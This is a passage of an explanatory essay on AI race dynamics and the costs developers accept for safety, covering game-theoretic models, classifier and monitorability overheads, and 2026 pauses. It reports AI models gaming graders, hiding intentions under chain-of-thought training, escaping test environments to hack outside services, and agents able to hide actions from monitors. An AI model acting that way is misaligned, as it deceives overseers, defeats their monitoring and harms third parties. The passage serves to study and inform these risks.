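Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the most risk, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

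The effect of information surprised the researchers. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that doesn't know it has a close rival has less reason to cut corners. Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the case. Armstrong and his colleagues suggested that sharing information could help when enmity and μ are low, and that secrecy could help when they are higher, though secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

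### Why a lead buys safety

When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team and on their enmity. Call the lead Δ. To win, the second team must choose a safety level below the leader's by more than Δ. Its own success would then be worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team gives up if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which means that the leader can safely choose

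s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows 0.6, because the second team has less to gain by taking a risk to win.

A developer needs a lead that is large compared with the capability it gives up for safety. In this model, complete safety lowers a team's capability by one unit, so μ is the spread in capability between teams relative to that loss. If containment would delay a team by 5.8 years, the earlier estimate for a k of 12,000, and the best and worst teams are never more than a year apart, μ is about 0.17. With three teams and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is then 94% to 96%, depending on what the teams know, and almost no team would adopt containment.

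Those percentages are too pessimistic to use as forecasts, because the model assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster. It also assumes a single race with one winner, equal enmity between all teams, and no customers, courts or regulators. Teams can't run out of money, and safety only slows them down, so the model includes qV but leaves out C.

### Adding a running cost and the risk of exposure

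Later models include the direct cost of safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams need a certain number of rounds to build a powerful AI. A team that follows safety procedures bears a cost in every round, while one that ignores them avoids this cost and moves faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that the public finds out a team is unsafe and stops buying its products.

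In a simple numerical example, two companies split a market worth 4 units per round in proportion to their speed. Safe development has a speed of 1 and costs 1 unit per round, while unsafe development has a speed of 1.5 and costs nothing. If both are safe, each earns 2 − 1 = 1. A company that goes unsafe alone takes 60% of the market and earns 2.4. If being exposed would reduce its earnings to zero, the chance of exposure has to be above about 58% before safety pays better in that round. The final prize for winning the race would raise that threshold.

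### How much of the pressure comes from rivals?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the competitive part of the cost with a model of three equal labs in the final stage of development, when AI automates more and more of the research. Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, and Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period.

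Racing labs stop slowing down when a further month, taken by all of them, would remove less than 8.3 points of hazard. That threshold has three parts:

- 0.25 points come from impatience, since a later payoff is worth less.
- 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.
- 7.5 points come from the prize, which a lab that slows down is more likely to lose.

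If one rule set the speed of all three labs, impatience would be their only remaining reason to avoid delay, and they would accept any extra month that cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% probability.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less. If one lab cuts its research almost to zero, its two rivals reduce the share of computing they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The lab gives up most of its chance at the prize, but the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule would bring.

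Gan's formula for the prize can be used to check the illustrative figures in the worked example. Among three evenly matched labs, a lab that delays by two weeks loses about 2% of its chance of winning, as in the example. A lab that delays by a year loses about half of its chance, which is somewhat less than the 70% in the example but still far too much to give up for a measure worth $1.5 billion.

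These numbers depend on a scenario rather than on data. Gan took the 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the prize so that racing labs would spend half their computing on research. The model therefore can't test whether the prize is what drives real companies. If the probability of catastrophe is 25% instead, the threshold drops from 8.3 points to 1.7. The prize then explains less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes.

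Better safety methods may also encourage labs to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs didn't speed up. But they do, so it falls only to 66%. A cheaper or stronger safeguard still helps, but by less than it would if developers changed nothing else.

### When rivals would stop together

Companies in a race may all prefer to slow down. Askell and her colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each expects to gain more by racing ahead. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a heavy loss if everyone cheats. Cooperation is harder between close rivals because a company that cheats is more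 likely to win the race.

Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless one earns 12. Each company earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does. If damages cut the 12 to 9, a company does better to be careful as long as it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to be careful too. If a company that is careful alone could still earn 2, that threshold would fall to 67%.

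The danger itself can have the same effect as damages. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that each decide when to stop developing, where a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. If another month of work raises a company's later profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of disaster, the company continues even if its rival stops. If the risk is 5%, the company prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too, because a rival that continued could still cause a disaster and would take its customers.

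At that level of risk, the companies stop if each can see at once what the other does and trusts it to act rationally, because a company that stops then knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they are slow to learn of each other's choices, neither may ever stop. The two economists cite public remarks from January 2026 that fit this pattern. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted anyone could enforce it.

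A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models companies that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Development is dangerous only when it gets ahead of safety. Suppose profits grow 2% a month if both companies race, and safety advances at 60% of racing speed. Keeping pace with safety gives 1.2% growth, so racing adds 0.8 percentage points. If racing carries a risk of disaster above 0.8% a month, both companies do better by jointly keeping pace with safety.

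The companies may race even when they would earn more together by keeping pace. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels they may race or keep pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Racing stops being a stable outcome only when the risk is high. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Neither company in the model cares about the public, and restraint would be easier if they did.

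Governments could reason in the same way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a two-player model in which racing is typically 85% safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a disaster is worth nothing to either player, racing is worth at most 0.85. When W is below 0.15, even a player that is certain to lose a safe contest does better if both pause. A larger W removes that guarantee, so the decision to pause depends heavily on whether leaders believe that the winner takes everything.

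### Testing the models on people

These models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race game on 338 people recruited online. Pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round, with the same round-by-round payoffs as in the two-company market above. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one. The player who had moved furthest received 100 units, or half of that in a tie. A winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Playing fewer unsafe rounds reduced this risk proportionally.

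Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, a player who always chose unsafe development against an always safe rival could expect about 109 units in the 10% risk group, 49 in the 60% group and 12 in the 90% group. Playing safe instead would bring 59. Participants still often chose unsafe development in all three groups. The researchers had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups but found no significant one. Their other prediction, that people who dislike risk would play safer, also failed.

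The rival's last move mattered more. If the two players were level and a player had been safe in the last round, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the player would now choose unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. The researchers also conclude that players who were ahead took fewer risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and it applies to players who had just played safe against a safe rival. For those who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that a larger lead made unsafe play slightly more likely.

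These patterns need confirmation because the researchers looked for them only after their planned tests had failed. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI accident could harm everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a version of the game with more than two companies, played by leading language models. The models chose more extreme strategies than the people had, so models would be a poor substitute for human players in such tests.

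### Does a tenfold cost rule out voluntary adoption?

*FHE Can't Save Us* concludes that no company under real competitive pressure would volunteer to pay ten times as much for training, and that the companies best able to use containment have the strongest financial reasons to avoid it. The adoption condition supports this for the largest training runs, but not for every run. At a k of 10, a $100 million run costs an extra $0.9 billion, less than the $1.5 billion the measure is worth in the example. If the run would normally need only a tenth of the company's computing, the company can start the contained run at once and q need not rise much, although its other projects would have to wait.

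The essay's point about lost deployment is stronger, because AI companies have made commitments they can meet only with large revenues. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites one news outlet's estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and reports that much of that money is committed years ahead. Such a company can't afford to keep its best model contained for long. Containment that releases the model after a test is easier to accept than Christiano's original design.

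Three things could still lead a company to pay a tenfold cost without being forced to.

The $30 billion loss in the example may be far too low for a company whose leaders believe that AI could kill them along with everyone else. If they value what they stand to lose at $1 trillion, cutting the risk by 5 percentage points is worth $50 billion to them, and they would pay $9 billion for it. But a company can contain only its own AI, so if three companies each add a third of the danger, none of them can remove more than a third by itself.

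**Liability.** Courts can raise L by making a company pay for harm to others, but only up to what the company can pay. If damages raised the company's loss from $30 billion to $200 billion, and the company was worth that much, the same 5-point cut would be worth $10 billion, enough to justify the tenfold cost on a $1 billion run. Liability has less effect when the company is small or when the harm would leave nobody to sue.

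A developer with a large lead can slow down without losing first place. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that a pause uses up the lead month for month, even if the developer later recovers some of the time because its computing grew during the pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a developer that starts six months ahead of its rival can pause for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. This result depends largely on how fast the rival is assumed to catch up.

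The table shows the chance that one of three labs wins the prize if it alone adopts a measure and its two rivals are level with each other. I calculated it using Gan's formula for the prize and the earlier delay formula, with computing growing fivefold a year.

| Overhead factor k | Delay | Chance if it starts level | Chance if it starts a year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no measure) | None | 33% | 55% |
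| 1.15 (trusted hardware) | 1 month | 32% | 53% |
| 10 | 17 months | 12% | 25% |
| 12,000 (encrypted prompts) | 70 months | 0.3% | 0.6% |

At a k of 10, a year's lead roughly doubles the lab's chance of winning, but the lab is still worse off than if it had started level and done nothing. At a k of 12,000, the lead makes almost no difference. The lead also shrinks while the lab waits. The model of Armstrong and his colleagues predicts that, with an enmity of 1, a leader whose advantage falls from 0.6 to 0.2 also cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.2.

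## What computing and quality costs have developers accepted?

The racing models predict that developers will accept small safety costs and refuse large ones. Some AI companies have published how much extra computing or lost quality a safeguard caused, so their choices partly test this prediction. Among safeguards that a leading company later used in some form, the largest published increase in running compute is 23.7%, or an overhead factor k of about 1.24.

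### Training models to follow preferences

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tested an earlier worry among researchers that teaching a model to behave well would make it worse at everything else. They gave programming problems to models of several sizes, with and without a long text before each problem containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The smaller models did significantly worse with the text, apparently because it confused them. The two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion weights, did noticeably better.

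The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested slightly lowered the scores of models of every size on Lambada, a word-prediction test. Changing the format of the questions made a much bigger difference, so this small loss is weak evidence of harm. The prompt was also 4,600 words long, which would fill roughly 6,000 of the 8,192 tokens that these models could read at once. Askell and colleagues largely avoided filling that space by training models to act as if the prompt were there. They warned that more intensive methods might still carry an alignment tax.

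Preference training is one of those methods. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model trains to produce answers that score well. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and other Anthropic researchers found the same pattern with this method. Small models scored worse on standard language tests after the training, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights scored as well or better. OpenAI had already found that customers preferred InstructGPT, and preference training soon became a normal step in building chat assistants.

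Large models can still lose some abilities, however. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares models trained only on raw text with the finished versions that companies release, using a test that covers 101 languages and on which guessing scores 50%. In all six model families, the finished version of the largest model scored lower than the raw-text version. The average drop was 1.0 percentage points for Qwen 3.5, 1.7 for Llama 3, 4.7 for Gemma 3 and 9.5 for Gemma 4.

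A loss of 5 points matters more in a language in which the model already scores poorly. If guessing scores 50%, a fall from 90% to 85% removes an eighth of the model's advantage over guessing, while a fall from 60% to 55% removes half. These losses come from all training after pretraining, including training for chat and coding, so safety accounts for only part of them. The companies released the models with these losses, whether or not they had measured them.

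### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, revived the worry that safety training makes models less capable. Teaching a model to reason this way can weaken its earlier safety training, so developers may need to repeat that training afterwards. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured how much the repeated training reduces reasoning accuracy. Training on a set of safety examples called DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model by 15.16 points and that of another model, LIMO, by 14.64. Another set, SafeChain, came from a larger DeepSeek model's own reasoning. The researchers suspected that such familiar material would reduce accuracy less, but it also left the 32-billion-weight model less safe than DirectRefusal did.

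Other researchers have since reduced this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several approaches. One team used safety examples with shorter reasoning and got a better balance between safety and ability. Another froze the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods shrink the tax but leave a slight loss.

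*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a newer training method that aims for no loss. It selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

In all of this work, researchers did the safety training themselves, so the results measure a loss in quality but don't show that any company accepted it. It would be hard to persuade a company to accept a loss of 15 points, because it could undo much of the gain that led the company to train a reasoning model, and customers could see it on public tests.

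### Filters on questions and answers

Anthropic's classifiers have the most complete public record of a safety measure's cost over time. These classifiers are separate AI models that read a conversation and block it if the content looks dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a list of allowed and forbidden topics, mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the user's question, and another checked the answer as the main model wrote it.

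The researchers behind Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) set the first version to be as strict as possible, and it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the research that the prototype refused too many harmless questions, needed too much computing and might not be practical to deploy.

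For the second version, Sharma and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and gave it many more examples of harmless content. This version needed 23.7% more computing than the unguarded model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This version covered only chemical weapons. The same method applied to the broader list of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the refusal rate depends heavily on how much a developer wants to block.

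In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the extra computing as "moderate" but gives no figure, so readers cannot tell whether it was still near 23.7%.

Anthropic's policy at the time committed it not to deploy a model capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, but it could not rule this out, so it could either pay for the classifiers or postpone the launch until it had finished its tests. Even 24% more computing costs little compared with months of lost sales. In its 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic credited the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers and wrote that the whole set of protections had proved feasible.

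Jan Leike, a co-author of the classifier research, had earlier thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too much for a commercial product. The classifiers may have exceeded that limit. But the company bears their running cost, and customers with harmless questions usually get the same answers as before, whereas a weaker model would have been worse for every customer.

### From 23.7% to about 1%

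Anthropic kept working to reduce these costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said that the original system's 23.7% computing overhead and extra refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of that system. A year earlier, the first paper had presented the same figures as proof that the system was viable. Both descriptions are fair, since a company may be willing to pay for about a quarter more computing on one important model but not on every model it sells.

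Cunningham and colleagues replaced the question classifier with one that read each answer together with its question. The new system caught more dangerous exchanges but used 50% more computing power than the previous one. They then reduced the computing power it needed in two steps.

They began by screening every exchange with a lighter classifier and passing only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The lighter classifier uses about a third as much computing per exchange and passes on about 10%. Checking 100 exchanges therefore takes as much computing as 33 + 10 = 43 runs of the better classifier instead of 100. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the computing further.

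In the second step, they replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the main model already produces while writing its answer. For one openly available model, they estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic.

The table uses their measurements. The third column assumes that the previous system had the same 23.7% overhead as the system in the first paper, which is only approximately true.

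| System | Cost relative to previous system | Approximate extra computing | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 36% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The last figure in the third column agrees well with Anthropic's own estimate. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% if the system guarded Claude Opus 4. Both published figures, 23.7% and about 1%, are therefore sound as company estimates, although they refer to different models. A company that spends $1 billion a year on answering questions would pay an extra $237 million at the higher rate and about $10 million at the lower one.

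The final system refuses 0.05% of questions, or about 500 in a million. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third from the table's starting figure of 0.073%. The two-classifier system refused even less than the final one.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the new system as guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran it on that model's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and call this a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system records what it would have blocked while customers still get their answers. In its announcement, Anthropic simply calls it a month of deployment. Anthropic used the earlier type of classifier in a product from May 2025, but it is less clear when, or how widely, the new, less compute-intensive one replaced it.

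According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar design, in which a quick first filter looks for dangerous topics and a second check that needs more computing runs only when the filter finds one.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

A second program can check a reasoning model's written working, known as its chain of thought, for signs of cheating or deception. Developers can lose this advantage if the working becomes misleading, or if the model does more of its thinking in internal numbers that nobody can read. OpenAI calls the sacrifice needed to prevent this a "monitorability tax" and has described two ways of making it.

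OpenAI has given up a training method that can improve a model when used lightly. *CoT Monitoring*, its March 2025 paper, reports an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor. Light training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with heavier training it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. The researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, and so lose the early gains too. OpenAI has committed to applying no direct pressure of this kind to its leading reasoning models, and confirmed this in 2026 when it published results for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has not quantified the loss.

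The second way is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared a series of models, the largest trained with about a hundred times as much initial computing as the smallest. By reasoning for longer, a small model could match a large one that reasoned less on science, mathematics and programming tests. The small model's reasoning was easier to monitor, but it used more computing.

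Suppose a large model needs 1,000 tokens for an answer, at a cost of one unit each. A smaller model costs a quarter of a unit per token but needs 6,000 tokens to do as well. Its answer costs 1,500 units, 1.5 times as much as the large model's, so k is 1.5. A developer could instead hold spending constant and accept slightly less ability. The customer might also wait longer for an answer, a delay that OpenAI left out of the comparison.

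OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that accepting this tax "may become necessary" as models improve and people use them for more important work. Its results show the trade-off only in test models, each trained once, so chance may have affected some of the differences. OpenAI has not named a product in which it chose the smaller model for this reason.

In September 2026, however, OpenAI began to release its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the model's safety documentation as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Forkast, another news site, attributed this to a design called recurrent depth, in which the model does more of its work in a form that people find harder to read, and said the design traded readability for ability. OpenAI still called readable reasoning a core goal of its research. It also found Astra less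 likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, which may have made the loss of readability easier to accept.

OpenAI has not reported how much ability Astra would have lost with a more readable design, so the size of the alignment tax it refused is unknown, though it may have been large. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of a race toward AI that cannot be monitored, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). A year earlier, he had co-written a position paper that asked developers to measure and report how well their models can be monitored.

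The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body representing leading AI companies, recommends designs that have to reason in readable text, "all else equal". That condition leaves developers room to choose a design that hides some of the reasoning. All else is rarely equal between competitors, and such a design becomes tempting when it makes the model better or cheaper.

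### Where encrypted computation is already in use

Full encryption takes thousands of times more computation than any of these safeguards, but FHE does have commercial uses. Apple has used homomorphic encryption on iPhones since 2024. Apps can look up a caller's identity on a server without revealing the caller's number, and the Photos app can match a landmark in a picture against an index on Apple's servers without revealing the picture to them. Microsoft's Edge browser uses related methods to check whether a user's saved passwords have leaked.

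Suppose a server holds the entries 7, 3, 9 and 5, and a phone wants to look up the third privately. The phone sends encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each ciphertext by the matching entry and adds up the results. The total is an encryption of 0 + 0 + 9 + 0 = 9, which only the phone can decrypt. The server does the same work on all four entries, so it can't tell which one the phone wanted.

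The calculation is very short. The server multiplies ciphertexts only once, and only by unencrypted numbers, so this simple form needs neither key switching nor refreshing, the two steps that take so much time when a language model runs under encryption. If an ordinary look-up takes a hundredth of a millisecond, a slowdown k of 10,000 raises that to a tenth of a second. With a similar k, Llama-3-8B takes four minutes to process a short prompt.

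Banks have tried encrypted computation because their data is valuable and privacy law limits how they can share it. In 2019 IBM researchers and the Brazilian bank Bradesco ran two steps of a customer-prediction system on encrypted financial records. They got results comparable to those of ordinary methods and judged the speed good enough for batch processing, in which a large job can run overnight.

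Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) describes uses of secure computation, a broader group of methods that includes MPC. Banks can look for fraud across institutions without showing one another their customers' records. Prio, a system developed at Stanford, adds up people's answers to sensitive questions, such as whether they have been exposed to COVID-19, without revealing any one person's answer. Addition is also the operation that uses the fewest resources in MPC.

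These uses have remained limited. The Stanford review points out that companies built around collecting their customers' data would have to pay for such protection and gain nothing from it. Apple is a partial exception, since it advertises privacy as a reason to buy its phones. The Stack reports that business customers have also been unwilling to accept FHE's long waits.

The claim about FHE is closer to the truth for long calculations. Apple's look-ups use a scheme from the same family, but they are short enough to finish without refreshing a ciphertext. Containment would have to refresh ciphertexts constantly. A developer that adopted it would also be in the position the Stanford review describes, paying for protection that mainly helps others.

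### Cost against adoption

The table at the end of this section compares these costs with what developers did. It leaves out delays and cancelled releases, and it probably makes developers look more willing to accept costs than they are, because rejected safeguards leave few records. Anthropic published the failure of its 44% prototype when it had a better version to announce. When a manager rejects a safeguard after an engineer estimates its cost, the developer usually doesn't publish a paper about it.

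Nearly all the cost figures for safeguards in commercial products come from the companies that sell those products. Anthropic's 23.7% figure for its classifiers, for example, is based on its own estimates of the cost of each token in a sample of its traffic, and on the assumption that its engineers would run the classifiers efficiently. Competitors or regulators would need access to a company's systems to check such figures.

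The apparent danger changed between decisions, as well as the cost. Anthropic switched on its classifiers when tests suggested that its newest model might help someone make a biological weapon. It had not needed them for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, although the method already existed. The company might have rejected even a 1% overhead if it had seen no such danger, and might have accepted far more than 24% if the danger had been clearer.

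| Safeguard | Published cost | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training (InstructGPT) | Roughly 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, paid once | Adopted by OpenAI in 2022, then across the industry |
| All training after the first stage, in six open model families | 1.0 to 9.5 points on a language test | Released with the loss, which comes only partly from safety |
| Repeating safety training on reasoning models (*Safety Tax*) | About 15 points of reasoning accuracy | Research only, 2025 |
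| Prototype classifiers | About 44% of traffic refused, and heavy computing | Not deployed |
| Improved classifiers | 23.7% more computing and 0.38 points more refusals | Similar classifiers in use with Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, at a "moderate" cost |
| Probe with classifier | About 1% more computing and 0.05% of traffic refused | Shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 |
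| No direct training pressure on the reasoning text | Not measured | OpenAI commitment, confirmed in 2026 |
| Smaller model that reasons for longer | More computing or slightly less ability | No named product |
| More readable design for a flagship model | Not published | GPT-6 Astra released in 2026 with less readable reasoning |
| Homomorphic encryption for look-ups | A large k on a tiny job | In use on iPhones since 2024 |
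| Homomorphic encryption for language models | k of about 3,000 to 17,000 | Research systems |

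## How much delay have developers accepted?

A developer can also stop or postpone work until its safeguards are ready. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this several times in 2026. The longest delay for which either company has given a length was a postponement of at least six weeks. Containment with an overhead factor k of 10 would delay a developer by about 17 months, and a factor of 1,000 by more than four years, even if the developer's computing grew fivefold every year.

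### A weaker promise to pause

In February, before nearly all of these stops, Anthropic relaxed its own rule about pausing. According to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers models that could cause catastrophic harm, committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

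Suppose Anthropic finds that its safeguards are too weak for its next model, and a rival is two months behind. The old pledge would have required it to stop. The new policy lets it continue if it decides that a two-month lead is not significant. The racing models described earlier predict a rule like this.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately stopped using its leading models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of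 work before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. This stage is risky because the model often has tools and can act on other computers.

On 7 August OpenAI gained a second reason for caution when early tests suggested that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI imposed its strictest security requirements on work with Astra and paused any of that work that did not yet meet them. It paused its largest planned RL run for more than two weeks and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If that pause began when OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, it lasted 38 days. Some smaller experimental runs were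 still paused at the start of September.

Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI had slowed its development. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million. OpenAI probably wasted less, because smaller jobs continued and it could give the GPUs other work, but the delay also postponed its income from Astra. At the same price, a safety measure that required ten times the GPU-hours for a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs would add about $3.9 billion.

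Some of the burden continues after a pause ends. OpenAI now runs automatic monitors on RL training and tests that involve tools, and estimates that they use roughly 20% as much computing as the work they monitor. OpenAI expects staff to stop a run if a monitor reports a serious breach and they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

### Anthropic's partial stops

On 19 August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that Anthropic credited its own guardrails with preventing the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused work too.

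Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems three times during tests that an outside contractor had set up wrongly. In response, it stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models for what Reuters reported as "several weeks", and its own such tests only briefly. It also paused the riskier RL environments (tasks together with their scoring) for several weeks. By 31 August both kinds of test had resumed, as had most of the RL, though some high-risk environments remained on hold until staff could review them or install a better monitor.

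Anthropic's account of these stops, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also describes earlier ones that did not follow a public incident. In February the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to tailor its work to its graders instead of doing the tasks well. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. Its teams had been producing environments faster than they could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty and reinstated them only after repairs.

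Also in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. Customers kept access to the existing models, so the company gave up some growth but little current income.

The summer stop did not settle whether the models were safe. In a later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that such behavior remained hard to detect.

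### An 11-day pause and a shelved model

OpenAI's August safeguards did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training and internal use of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from isolated areas and reached the internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses.

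The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company restarted training with internet access blocked. On 22 October two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The eleven-day pause was long enough for OpenAI to repair the faults it found, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that it found enough of them.

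OpenAI also gave up a product launch. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests. OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is the closest any company came in 2026 to the lost deployment that containment would cause, but the loss was smaller because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, launched less than a month before.

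### A delay without an incident

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the longest of these delays on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that a complete stop to AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies should slow down. Anthropic had therefore postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

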